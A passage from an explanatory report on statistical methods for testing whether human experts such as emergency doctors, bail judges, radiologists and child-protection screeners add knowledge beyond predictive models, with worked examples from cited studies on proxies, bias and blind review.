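The model's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best possible rescaling of the expert's predictions. Yet when Alur and colleagues created 100 data sets of 1,000 cases each and ran the test on 100 pairs from each, it detected the expert's extra knowledge in 94 data sets. When they matched the cases on Z as well as X, so that the expert had no extra knowledge, the test gave a false alarm in 3.

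Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the test can miss real knowledge when the sample is small. In another simulation, every pair contained one case of each outcome, and the recorded features did not help predict which was which. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who got 60% of the pairs the right way round. With 25 pairs, the expert had to get about 75% right for the test to have the same chance.

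### The emergency doctors

For the 3,617 bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues matched patients in pairs on the nine characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score and shuffled the doctors' decisions 1,000 times. They ran the test with different numbers of pairs. All pairs matched exactly except 265 of the 1,808 in the largest run.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
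|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were indistinguishable by the score, only 44 could provide any evidence, mainly because the doctors admitted 86% of all patients. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors admitted the patient who later had a bad outcome and discharged the one who didn't.

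The doctors' extra knowledge may still have been in the hospital's records. The score uses only nine facts, and four of them are measurements that it sorts into broad bands. Two patients in the same haemoglobin band may have different levels, and a doctor can read the exact figures. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the exact measurements. No two patients then matched perfectly, but the 1,000 closest pairs were very similar, and the swaps still added errors in 36 pairs and removed them in 6. So reading the exact figures explains little of the result. Other facts in the record, such as earlier diagnoses, could still explain some of it.

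A more serious doubt is that the decision may affect which outcomes the hospital records. One of the bad outcomes is an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, which a discharged patient can't have unless they return. If the bleeding stops by itself at home, the hospital records a good outcome, although the same patient might have had the procedure if admitted. It also records a good outcome if a discharged patient bleeds again and goes to a different hospital system. Both problems make the doctors look better informed than they are.

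Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. This partly addresses the problem, but the specialist considers only patients the emergency doctor has admitted. By a rough calculation, this could explain all of the 42-to-2 imbalance only if about nine in ten of the discharged patients who would have had a bad outcome in hospital went uncounted. That seems too many, so the doctors probably did know something the model did not, though how much they knew is less clear than the tiny p-values suggest.

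### When good matches are scarce

If the paired cases aren't similar enough, the test can make an expert appear to have knowledge they don't have. Suppose one patient in a pair has slightly lower blood pressure than the other. A doctor who uses only the record will be a little more likely to admit that patient, who is also a little more likely to bleed. Swapping the decisions will then tend to add errors, just as it would if the doctor had private information.

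Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who used three recorded features and nothing else. With 500 cases, false alarms became much more common as the number of pairs grew, because each new pair was a worse match than the last. When they paired all the cases, the test wrongly detected private information every time.

They also proved a limit on the risk of a false alarm:

risk ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

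α is the chosen standard, usually 5%, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffles. If an expert has no private information, the two judgements in a perfectly matched pair are equally likely to be either way round. In an imperfect pair, the chance differs from one half, and ε is the largest such difference in any pair. With 100 pairs, 1,000 shuffles and an ε of 0.001, the limit is about 15%. With an ε of 0.01, it is 68%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The real risk may be much lower, but nobody can calculate ε without knowing how the expert makes decisions.

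An analyst can check how closely the two cases in each pair match and drop the pairs that are furthest apart, though this leaves less evidence. More data help little when there are many features. In Alur and colleagues' analysis, the distance between matched cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. With nine continuous features, halving the distance would take about 500 times as many cases.

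For records with hundreds of features, Alur and colleagues suggest either using more sophisticated statistical tests or training two models, one on X alone and one on X plus the expert's judgement, and seeing which predicts new cases better. Comparing two models is easy, but it doesn't give a p-value with such a clear meaning.

### Groups that a model cannot tell apart

A hospital would also want to know which patients its doctors can tell apart. Exact matching is a poor guide to this because it can split patients into very small groups. When Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine characteristics in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, most of the 669 groups had only a handful of people.

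A method that Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, set out in more general terms uses larger groups. The patients in a group need not be identical, as long as no model of a chosen type can predict which of them will have the outcome. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable to a class of models F if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here α is a small tolerance, not a significance level as before. The class might be eight existing programs, or every decision tree at most three yes-or-no questions deep. The analyst divides all the cases into such groups and checks whether the expert's judgement still varies with the outcome within each group.

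If it does, even a very simple use of the judgement improves on the models. Within each group, the analyst fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. Alur, Raghavan and Shah proved that

error of the line + 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in F + 2α

where the errors are mean squared errors within the group. Suppose half of the patients in a group have a bad outcome and the models can't say which half. A doctor admits half of the group, and 60% of those admitted have a bad outcome, compared with 40% of those discharged. The covariance is 0.05, so the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24. If the doctor's decisions are unrelated to the outcome in some other group, the line there is flat and the prediction ignores them.

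The proof covers both private information and patterns that the chosen models can't express. An experiment on chest X-rays illustrates the second. Eight programs from a public competition and three radiologists looked for a collapsed lung in 500 X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well. But for 148 of the patients (29.6%), all eight programs classified the lung as collapsed, and the radiologists could partly separate the true cases from the false alarms. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so private information can't explain their advantage.

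Alur and colleagues describe the radiologists as outperforming every program in this group, but that depends on the measure. They used the correlation between answers and truth, on which a program that always says yes scores zero. The percentages they report imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so always saying yes would give 106 correct answers. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without a collapsed lung but missed 17 of the 106 with one, for a total of 107 correct answers. The second radiologist had 97 correct answers and the third had 107.

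The radiologists' answers were still informative. When the first radiologist said no, the lung was healthy in 18 of 35 cases, compared with 42 of 148 in the whole group. But a hospital that replaced the programs' answers with a radiologist's would make about as many errors as before and would miss more collapsed lungs. The "truth" was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share could be mistaken for knowledge.

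In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether they had succeeded. The model was given 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, and was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Yet within each of the three subsets of photographs that the model couldn't separate further, the human guesses were still correlated with the actual results. The guessers could see the whole photograph, so they may well have used details that weren't among the 33 facts.

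For the bleeding patients, the same method reduced the 669 groups to seven. Alur and colleagues formed the seven groups using 2,893 patients and checked them on the other 724. The doctors' decisions still carried information about who would have a bad outcome, but adding them to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Alur and colleagues then considered policies that, for each of the seven groups, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctors. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such policies. One of them leaves one group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It would admit 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with the doctors' 99.7%, and 53.6% of the patients who didn't, compared with 77.0%. Guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who have a bad outcome, so a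 hospital probably couldn't adopt it. It is also only slightly better than admitting everyone with a score above 2, which admits about 97% of the patients who had a bad outcome and about 57% of the rest. Even this small advantage may be partly luck, because they chose the policy using the same 724 patients they evaluated it on.

### What the extra knowledge is worth

An expert's knowledge isn't always useful, because a slightly better estimate of risk often leads to the same decision. Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves the best decision someone could make. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this idea to people who work with a model.

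The analyst first lists the possible actions and the possible facts, and gives a score to each combination. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that finds nothing, and a value in between, such as 0.5, for doing no biopsy. The analyst then imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how likely disease is given some piece of information V, and always takes the action with the best expected score. If R(V) is this person's average score, and R(∅) is their average score with no information about the patient, then

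value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

To find what the expert adds to a model, the analyst can compare the ideal score with both pieces of information to the ideal score with the model's prediction alone:

value of the expert's judgement = R(prediction and judgement) − R(prediction)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of disease. The best choice is to biopsy none of them, which scores 0.5 per patient. Now suppose a doctor's opinion splits them into 50 patients with a 60% risk and 50 with a 20% risk. The ideal decision-maker orders biopsies only for the first 50, scoring an average of 0.6 for them and 0.5 for the others. The overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so the doctor's opinion is worth 0.05 per patient.

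If the doctor's opinion had split the patients into a 45% group and a 35% group, it would have been worth nothing, because both risks are below 50% and nobody would have a biopsy. With enough patients, ExpertTest would still give overwhelming evidence that the doctor knew something. But if avoiding a biopsy scored only 0.4, the 45% group should have one, and the same opinion would be worth 0.025. The value depends on the scores, so Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of scores when people disagree about them.

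Guo and colleagues mainly want to know how much an explanation of a model's prediction could help a doctor. They calculate the reverse of the value above, which is how much useful information the data contains beyond what the doctor's decisions already reflect. They also prove that an explanation computed only from X and the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It may still help a real doctor, because people don't extract everything from the data. Private information, by contrast, can improve even the ideal decision.

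These values are upper limits on what a hospital could gain. They are easy to overestimate with complicated data such as X-rays, where nearly every case is unique, so the ideal decision-maker can appear to be right every time. Guo and colleagues address this by clustering similar cases and checking the results on new data.

### Judges who override an algorithm

In all of these tests, an analyst works out afterwards how to use the expert's knowledge. Many institutions instead show the expert the model's recommendation and let them override it, hoping they will do so when they know something important. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this using 37,855 cases from 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

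A simple points system gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the 16% with the highest score for a new arrest. The judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to jail someone and 12% of those to release someone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

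A judge may override the algorithm just because they want to release more or fewer people. To remove the effect of this preference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, the algorithm also releases 90%, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants by risk the same way will then have the same misconduct rate, so a higher or lower rate means the judge ranks defendants differently.

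The algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, so the problem of selective labels returns. The researchers solved it by extrapolating. For all defendants below some risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. This works because the judges saw similar defendants, and many released nearly everyone with a low score.

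By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% split in the abstract of the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

About 69% of the judges apparently did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the margin of error is wide. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants, including those in jail, would have if released. So the defendants whom judges released seem to have been slightly riskier than average. Releasing everyone would lower the rate among released defendants but raise the total, from about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants at the judges'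 release rate of 83% to about 15.

These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. If analysts assume nothing about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But a more cautious extrapolation, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best about the judges beyond that point, still gives at least 87%. Different priorities don't seem to explain the result. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 74% in every group of defendants they examined separately.

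Studies of other professions give mixed results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### How the better judges differ

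The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify exactly the best 10%. To study what the better judges do, Angelova and colleagues used a looser definition of "high-skill", which includes every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Some of these judges are therefore probably worse than the algorithm, but as a group their decisions led to 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the algorithm's would have, while the other judges' decisions led to 3.5 points more.

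The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and used the facts in its formula in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts. The two models' decisions led to almost the same misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the other judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the high-skill judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked, while the others were mostly adding noise.

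Some of that contrast is built in, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared. But luck doesn't explain all of it, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance.

The extra information probably didn't come from watching the defendant. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They relied on a written report, which contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and warnings from court staff. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. Low-skill judges were also more willing to release people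 who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning on their report, both of which did predict misconduct. However, adding such facts to the models of the judges' decisions barely changed the models' misconduct rates, so most of what the better judges knew remains unidentified.

Low-skill judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges lowered their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed theirs. The people released during those shifts behaved no better than usual.

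In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race than the other judges did when deciding whether to set money bail, and more to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's ability to pay. The differences are small and based on what a few judges said about themselves, so they should be treated only as leads to investigate.

In the court records, high-skill judges set money bail less often, and more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges used private information about what each defendant needed. But supervision or treatment may also have made defendants more likely to come to court and stay out of trouble. In that case, some of the high-skill judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did rather than from predicting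 it better.

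## When the model predicts the wrong target

A bail judge who orders drug treatment may want to help the defendant as well as get them to court. A model trained to predict missed court dates covers only the second aim. Its target is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the expert is supposed to judge. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the proxy and what the expert is supposed to judge the "construct gap". The usual accuracy tests can't reveal this gap because they compare the model's predictions with the same proxy.

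Sometimes an institution has the right goal but measures it badly. For example, child-protection agencies record which reports of abuse their social workers confirmed, but social workers vary in what they are willing to confirm. If 20% of the reported children in each of two towns have been abused, but social workers confirm 50% of those cases in one town and 80% in the other, the records will show abuse rates of 10% and 16%. A model trained on these records will rate children in the second town as 60% more likely to be victims, and more data from the same two towns won't correct the error.

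A target can also leave out a goal altogether. An agency may have a perfect record of which children it took from their parents, but its staff also worry about children who are going hungry and could safely stay at home if their parents had some help.

The expert's intervention can also change the outcome. Suppose 40 of every 100 children in one kind of case would end up in foster care if nobody helped the family. The agency visits all 100 families, and its help keeps 30 of those 40 children safely at home. The records show 10 removals, so a model will predict a 10% risk for the next such case. That prediction is correct as long as the agency keeps visiting. If managers took the low figure as a reason to stop, they would leave 40 children in danger.

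### Removal from the home and risk to the child

All three problems can arise at a child-abuse hotline. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener takes each call and decides whether to send an investigator. The county gives the screener a risk score from a model that predicts whether the child will be removed from the home within two years.

The screener has to answer the broader question of whether the child is at risk of any kind. In Washington, D.C., for example, the *Hotline Policy* (2020) of CFSA, the city's child-protection agency, requires a report to describe suspected maltreatment that meets the definition of abuse or neglect. When staff can't tell whether to accept a report, they can refer it to a review team that meets twice a day.

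Removal from the home is much less common than abuse or neglect. The National Academies' *New Directions in Child Abuse and Neglect Research* (2014) reports that American agencies identified about 681,000 child victims in 2011. Most confirmed reports did not lead to placement outside the home. A model trained on removals therefore learns to treat most confirmed victims like children who were never in danger. Even a child who dies at home before anyone steps in counts as not removed.

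Removals also depend on policy. In *A Fatal Collision*, a critical account of child protection in Washington State, Cohen writes that the number of children in foster care there fell from 9,171 to 4,971 while the number of reports held steady. Shorter stays in care could explain part of the fall, but it is hard to believe that the danger to children nearly halved.

Still, the county had sensible reasons to choose removal as the target. Removal is a serious event that leaves a clear record, and screeners don't decide on it, so the model isn't simply predicting the screener's opinion. The alternatives also have problems. Abuse, for example, is confirmed unevenly.

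### Finding what screeners agree on

De-Arteaga and colleagues use screeners' past decisions as further evidence of what the hotline is for. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a model to predict, from the recorded features of a call, whether the screener sent an investigator.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome, which here is removal from the home.
3. Look for calls on which the two diverge, such as those that nearly always lead to an investigation but seldom to a removal.
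4. Check that the first model's confident predictions reflect the decisions of many screeners.
5. Give each past call a new label for training. Where screeners agree, use their decision. Elsewhere, use the recorded outcome.
6. Train a final model on these labels.

The fourth step is necessary because only one screener assesses each call, so nobody can see directly whether others would have agreed. A confident prediction might reflect agreement across the office. But if one screener works most nights and takes nearly all the calls from a certain hospital, the model may be just as confident about those calls after learning only that screener's habits.

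One way to find out would be to delete each screener's calls in turn and retrain the model. Influence functions, an older statistical tool, give an approximate answer without retraining. If f(x) is the model's prediction for call x, then deleting screener e's calls changes it by about

(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

where the sum runs over the calls that e handled and n is the total number of calls. Lᵢ is the model's error on call i, and ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which the model's settings would move if they no longer had to fit that call. H measures how firmly all the calls together hold the settings in place. ∇f(x) measures how much the prediction for x responds when the settings move.

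Suppose the model gives two calls a 96% chance of an investigation. For the first, removing one particular screener's calls from the training data would lower the prediction to 61%, while removing anyone else's would barely change it, so the 96% mostly reflects that person's decisions. For the second, removing any one screener's calls would change the prediction by no more than a point or two, so screeners generally appear to agree.

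The table shows how the new labels would work for three invented kinds of call.

| Kind of call | Calls that screeners investigate | Investigations that end in removal | Label used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violent parent has since left the home | 97% | 3% | The screener's decision |
| A messy house and no other concern | 2% | Too few to say | The screener's decision |
| A long family history and a vague new worry | 55% | 20% | Removal |

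A model trained only on removals would rank the violent parent's child near the bottom, because the other parent can usually keep the child. The final model would rank that child near the top. The second row also helps with selective labels, because the screeners' agreement provides a label for calls that almost never led to an investigation.

This method uses expert decisions differently from the tests for private information. If a screener acts on fear in a child's voice that the record doesn't mention, the first model can't predict the decision confidently, and the method falls back on removal as its target. The method can therefore recover a goal that screeners apply predictably to recorded facts, but not information missing from the record.

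Mixing the labels also has drawbacks. Screeners would presumably investigate nearly every call about a child with a 60% chance of removal, just as they investigate nearly every call about the violent parent who has left. Both kinds of call then get almost the same label, so the final model loses most of the information in the outcomes about which is more urgent. Its score also isn't the probability of any single event, so a county would have to explain to its screeners what a high score means.

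### What the method found

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the approach on 46,544 hotline calls. The 2021 version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* reports that the deployed model's target did not fully capture some high-risk cases that worried the screeners. The new approach flagged a larger share of these cases.

This is good evidence that the construct gap exists at the hotline and affects which children a model would flag. It is weaker evidence that the new model protects children better, because a model trained on decisions the screeners agreed on should find more of the cases that worry screeners, whether or not they are right to worry.

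Simulations can help with this, because researchers know the right answer for each case they create. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated clinical decisions. Across the simulations and the hotline data, they found that learning from both outcomes and expert decisions gave better predictions than learning from either alone. But a simulation can only show that the method works when experts behave as the researchers assumed.

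### Predicting cost instead of illness

A poor target can do harm even when experts don't object to it. American health systems use commercial models to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used model that predicts the cost of each patient's care.

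The cost of a patient's care depends on both how sick the patient is and whether they can get care, so it is an imperfect proxy for illness. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost could predict both figures exactly and still put the second patient lower on the list for help.

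Health systems in the United States spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra-help programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

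The health system mismeasured the outcome it cared about. It wanted to find the patients in greatest need but used cost to measure need, and the error in that measure depended on race. An insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending could have used the same predictions without making this mistake.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained their own models to predict different targets, using the same patients and the same recorded features. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The original model's problem therefore wasn't a lack of information about the patients.

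Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the model's scores with direct signs of illness, such as poorly controlled disease. Comparing the model with doctors would have revealed much less, because the doctors who helped decide who joined the programme corrected only a small part of the disparity.

### When the experts' scale misses the damage

With knee pain, by contrast, the experts' measure was at fault. Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Doctors might reasonably attribute the extra pain to something outside the knee, such as stress, but it could also come from knee damage that the scale misses.

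To tell these explanations apart, researchers used data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations to predict how much knee pain each patient reported. They then tested it on 11,320 more observations, from 1,295 patients who were not in the training set.

If the researchers had trained the network only to predict the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to ignore whatever the grades leave out. They instead made the patient's report the main target, which gave the network a chance to find other signs of damage. The network received only the X-ray, so it couldn't use a patient's answers about stress or work.

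Patients reported pain on a 100-point scale. The table shows the average gap between groups, before and after the researchers adjusted for each measure of damage.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain, in points | Gap after adjusting for the radiologists' grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower-income patients and others | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
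| Patients without a college degree and others | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. The network was not very good at predicting any one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. But once the researchers knew the network's prediction, the grade added no detectable information. The radiologists and the network had the same images, so the difference can't be due to information that only one of them had.

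The network might instead have learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. The researchers found that it still predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. This shows that the network had found real signs of pain, but it doesn't show that those signs explain the whole 43%.

A further experiment gives a more conservative estimate. The researchers trained a version of the network on data with no Black patients, so it couldn't learn to link being Black with being in pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but more diverse data averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference may be due to kinds of damage more common in Black patients, or partly to the network recognising race. Either way, the radiologists' scale seems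 to have missed something in the knee.

This could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that considers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage with the network instead of the grade, and kept the total number of severely damaged knees the same, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not show that surgery would help those additional patients, and they couldn't say what the network was detecting in the images.

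### Agreement may be a shared prejudice

The knee study also shows a weakness in learning from experts who agree. Radiologists who learned the same scale will agree on the grades of many knees. An analyst who applied the hotline method to them would find broad agreement, use their grades as labels, and train a model that overlooks the same damage they do. The check on individual influence wouldn't detect the mistake, because it doesn't come from one or two people.

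At a hotline, the shared habit could be a prejudice. Suppose screeners investigate 97% of calls about poor families in a certain neighbourhood, and only 3 of every 100 investigations end in removal. There are at least two explanations:

- The children are in danger. Without a visit, 30 of every 100 would end up in foster care, but the help that follows the visit keeps 27 of them safely at home.
- The screeners are prejudiced. Only 3 of every 100 children are in serious danger, and the visits make no difference to the other 97 except to frighten their parents.

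Under either explanation, the county's records of calls, decisions and removals would be the same, as would the measures of agreement, and the method would train the final model to flag the neighbourhood. If the first explanation is true, the model has recovered a goal that the removal target left out, but if the second is true, it has turned the screeners' prejudice into a score that the county may present as objective.

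De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated experts with shared biases and found that the method can fail. Analysts should compare the method's results for families of different races, but a difference could mean either that one group faces more danger or that screeners are quicker to suspect that group. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out bias, since screeners could be prejudiced against poor families of every race.

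Researchers who studied bail could learn from the defendants whom only lenient judges released. But when nearly every screener decides to act on a certain kind of call, the records include hardly any similar families whom the agency left alone. As agreement among screeners increases, the records therefore provide less evidence about whether their decision is justified.

The county could look at what investigators find in the homes they visit. That would be better evidence than the screeners' decisions, but investigators work for the same agency as the screeners and may share their suspicions. Hospital records of children's injuries come from outside the agency, but they would miss much of the neglect that worries screeners and would not show when a visit had prevented an injury.

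## Tracing a disagreement to its cause and collecting the missing data

When the statistics fit several explanations, as they do at the hotline, someone has to read the case files. A reviewer who reads only the files where the expert and the model disagree most can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Magistrates in Harris County, Texas, hold hearings on the more serious misdemeanours to decide whether a defendant can go home on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or must pay bail. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, modelled the decisions of 21 magistrates in 22,361 cases. For each magistrate, they generated all the small decision trees that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one did, and looked for cases that every tree got wrong. These errors, which were unlikely to be a quirk of one model, made up between 2% and 33%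 of a magistrate's cases.

The researchers then read the hearing records and probable-cause forms for a sample of these cases. In every one they found an error in the data, a charge from outside the county that the data didn't include, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had entered in a usable form.

That explanation may be incomplete, because court data contain many errors and most hearings probably include some detail that never reaches the database. If 90% of the well-predicted cases had the same problems, the problems would explain very little. A reviewer should therefore read a mix of well-predicted and poorly predicted cases without knowing which is which.

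By reading the files, Manchanda and colleagues discovered that magistrates sometimes gave a personal bond to someone with a felony charge pending because they expected the felony case to bring punishment for any new offence. From the misdemeanour records alone, these decisions would have looked careless. The researchers then added features from the felony records to their models.

### Blind review

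Reviewers should also not know which answer came from the expert and which from the model. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers, in which screeners looked at applicants whom an algorithm had chosen for interview. Excluding applicants who withdrew, screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choices agreed with 60% of them, while those who knew agreed with 85%. The company had already promised interviews to the applicants this second group reviewed, so objecting would have changed nothing. Some screeners may have agreed just to save trouble, but whatever the reason, their agreement was not independent of the algorithm's choices.

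A hospital could review its disagreements about bleeding patients like this:

1. Draw a random sample of cases in which the doctor admitted and the score would have discharged, and of cases the other way round. Add some cases in which they agreed.
2. Remove the doctor's decision, the score and the outcome from each file.
3. Have two specialists read each file separately, decide what they would have done, and write down the facts that settled it.
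4. Show them the two original answers in random order, without saying whose they are, and ask which has better support in the file.
5. Reveal the outcome and compare.

The outcome stays hidden until the end because a specialist who knows that a patient bled will easily find warning signs in the file.

The specialists can only judge what is in the file. If they usually prefer the score's answer but the doctors' decisions match the outcomes better, the doctors were probably responding to something they saw at the bedside and never wrote down, which rereading the file won't reveal.

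### When the expert's answer is wrong

Review can also show that the reference answers are wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the experts who contributed them, and compared the final answers of several AI agents. At first they thought that the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had got several problems wrong. On closer review, and after consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

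Other disagreements in the same set had different causes. Two questions did not fully specify a convention, so the researchers changed the marking to accept more than one answer. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 got one problem wrong because it mistakenly took its starting values from a related paper instead of the question. The only problem Astra failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The person who set it had private information, since they already knew the equation, and the intended solution also relied on a loose reading of the question.

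The experts rechecked their work knowing that Astra disagreed with it. That knowledge matters less in physics than in a hospital, because anyone competent can check a calculation line by line. But rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score and never lower it, since nobody looks for problems on which the expert and the model made the same mistake. The bias is probably small here, because most of the answers were numbers that an expert and a model would rarely get wrong in the same way. With yes-or-no diagnoses, shared mistakes would be common, and a reviewer would need to recheck some of the agreements too.

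### Asking experts for their reasons

In child protection, nobody can recalculate whether a child was in danger, so the next step is to find out what the expert was thinking. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of an algorithm in child protection, similarly used notes of workers' discussions, which suggest that workers who had the algorithm turned their attention to information that complemented it.

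Records made at the time are better evidence than later interviews, because the worker writes them before knowing how the case turned out. But people also give reasons to justify a decision they have already made, and they can't report a cue they don't know they are using. A stated reason is therefore only a candidate for the missing variable.

Researchers can also look for candidates in what experts write. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a study by Baron and colleagues of child-protection investigators in Michigan, who visit homes and decide whether to open a case. About 36% of the investigators outperformed a model trained on the structured records, and how they used those records did not explain why.

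Baron and colleagues trained another model to predict from an investigator's notes whether the case would be opened. They grouped cases with the same risk according to the structured records. Within each group, they picked the notes that pointed most strongly towards opening a case and those that pointed most strongly against it. A language model then read both sets and described the differences as five themes, such as confirmed injuries and evidence that the child was receiving adequate care. The five themes captured about 84% of what the notes could predict about the decision.

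The better investigators recorded evidence of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often than the others, and ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse 7.3 points more often. Perhaps they look harder for facts that might prove their suspicions wrong. Or they may just keep fuller notes, or write down reassuring facts after deciding to close a case. Training other investigators to look for such facts, and seeing whether their decisions improve, would help to show which explanation is right.

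A search like this can produce thousands of candidates, and some will fit the data by luck. Dell and Rambachan cite a search that generated 3,296 candidates, of which only 13 remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers should test a candidate on cases they didn't use to find it.

### The test for a missing variable

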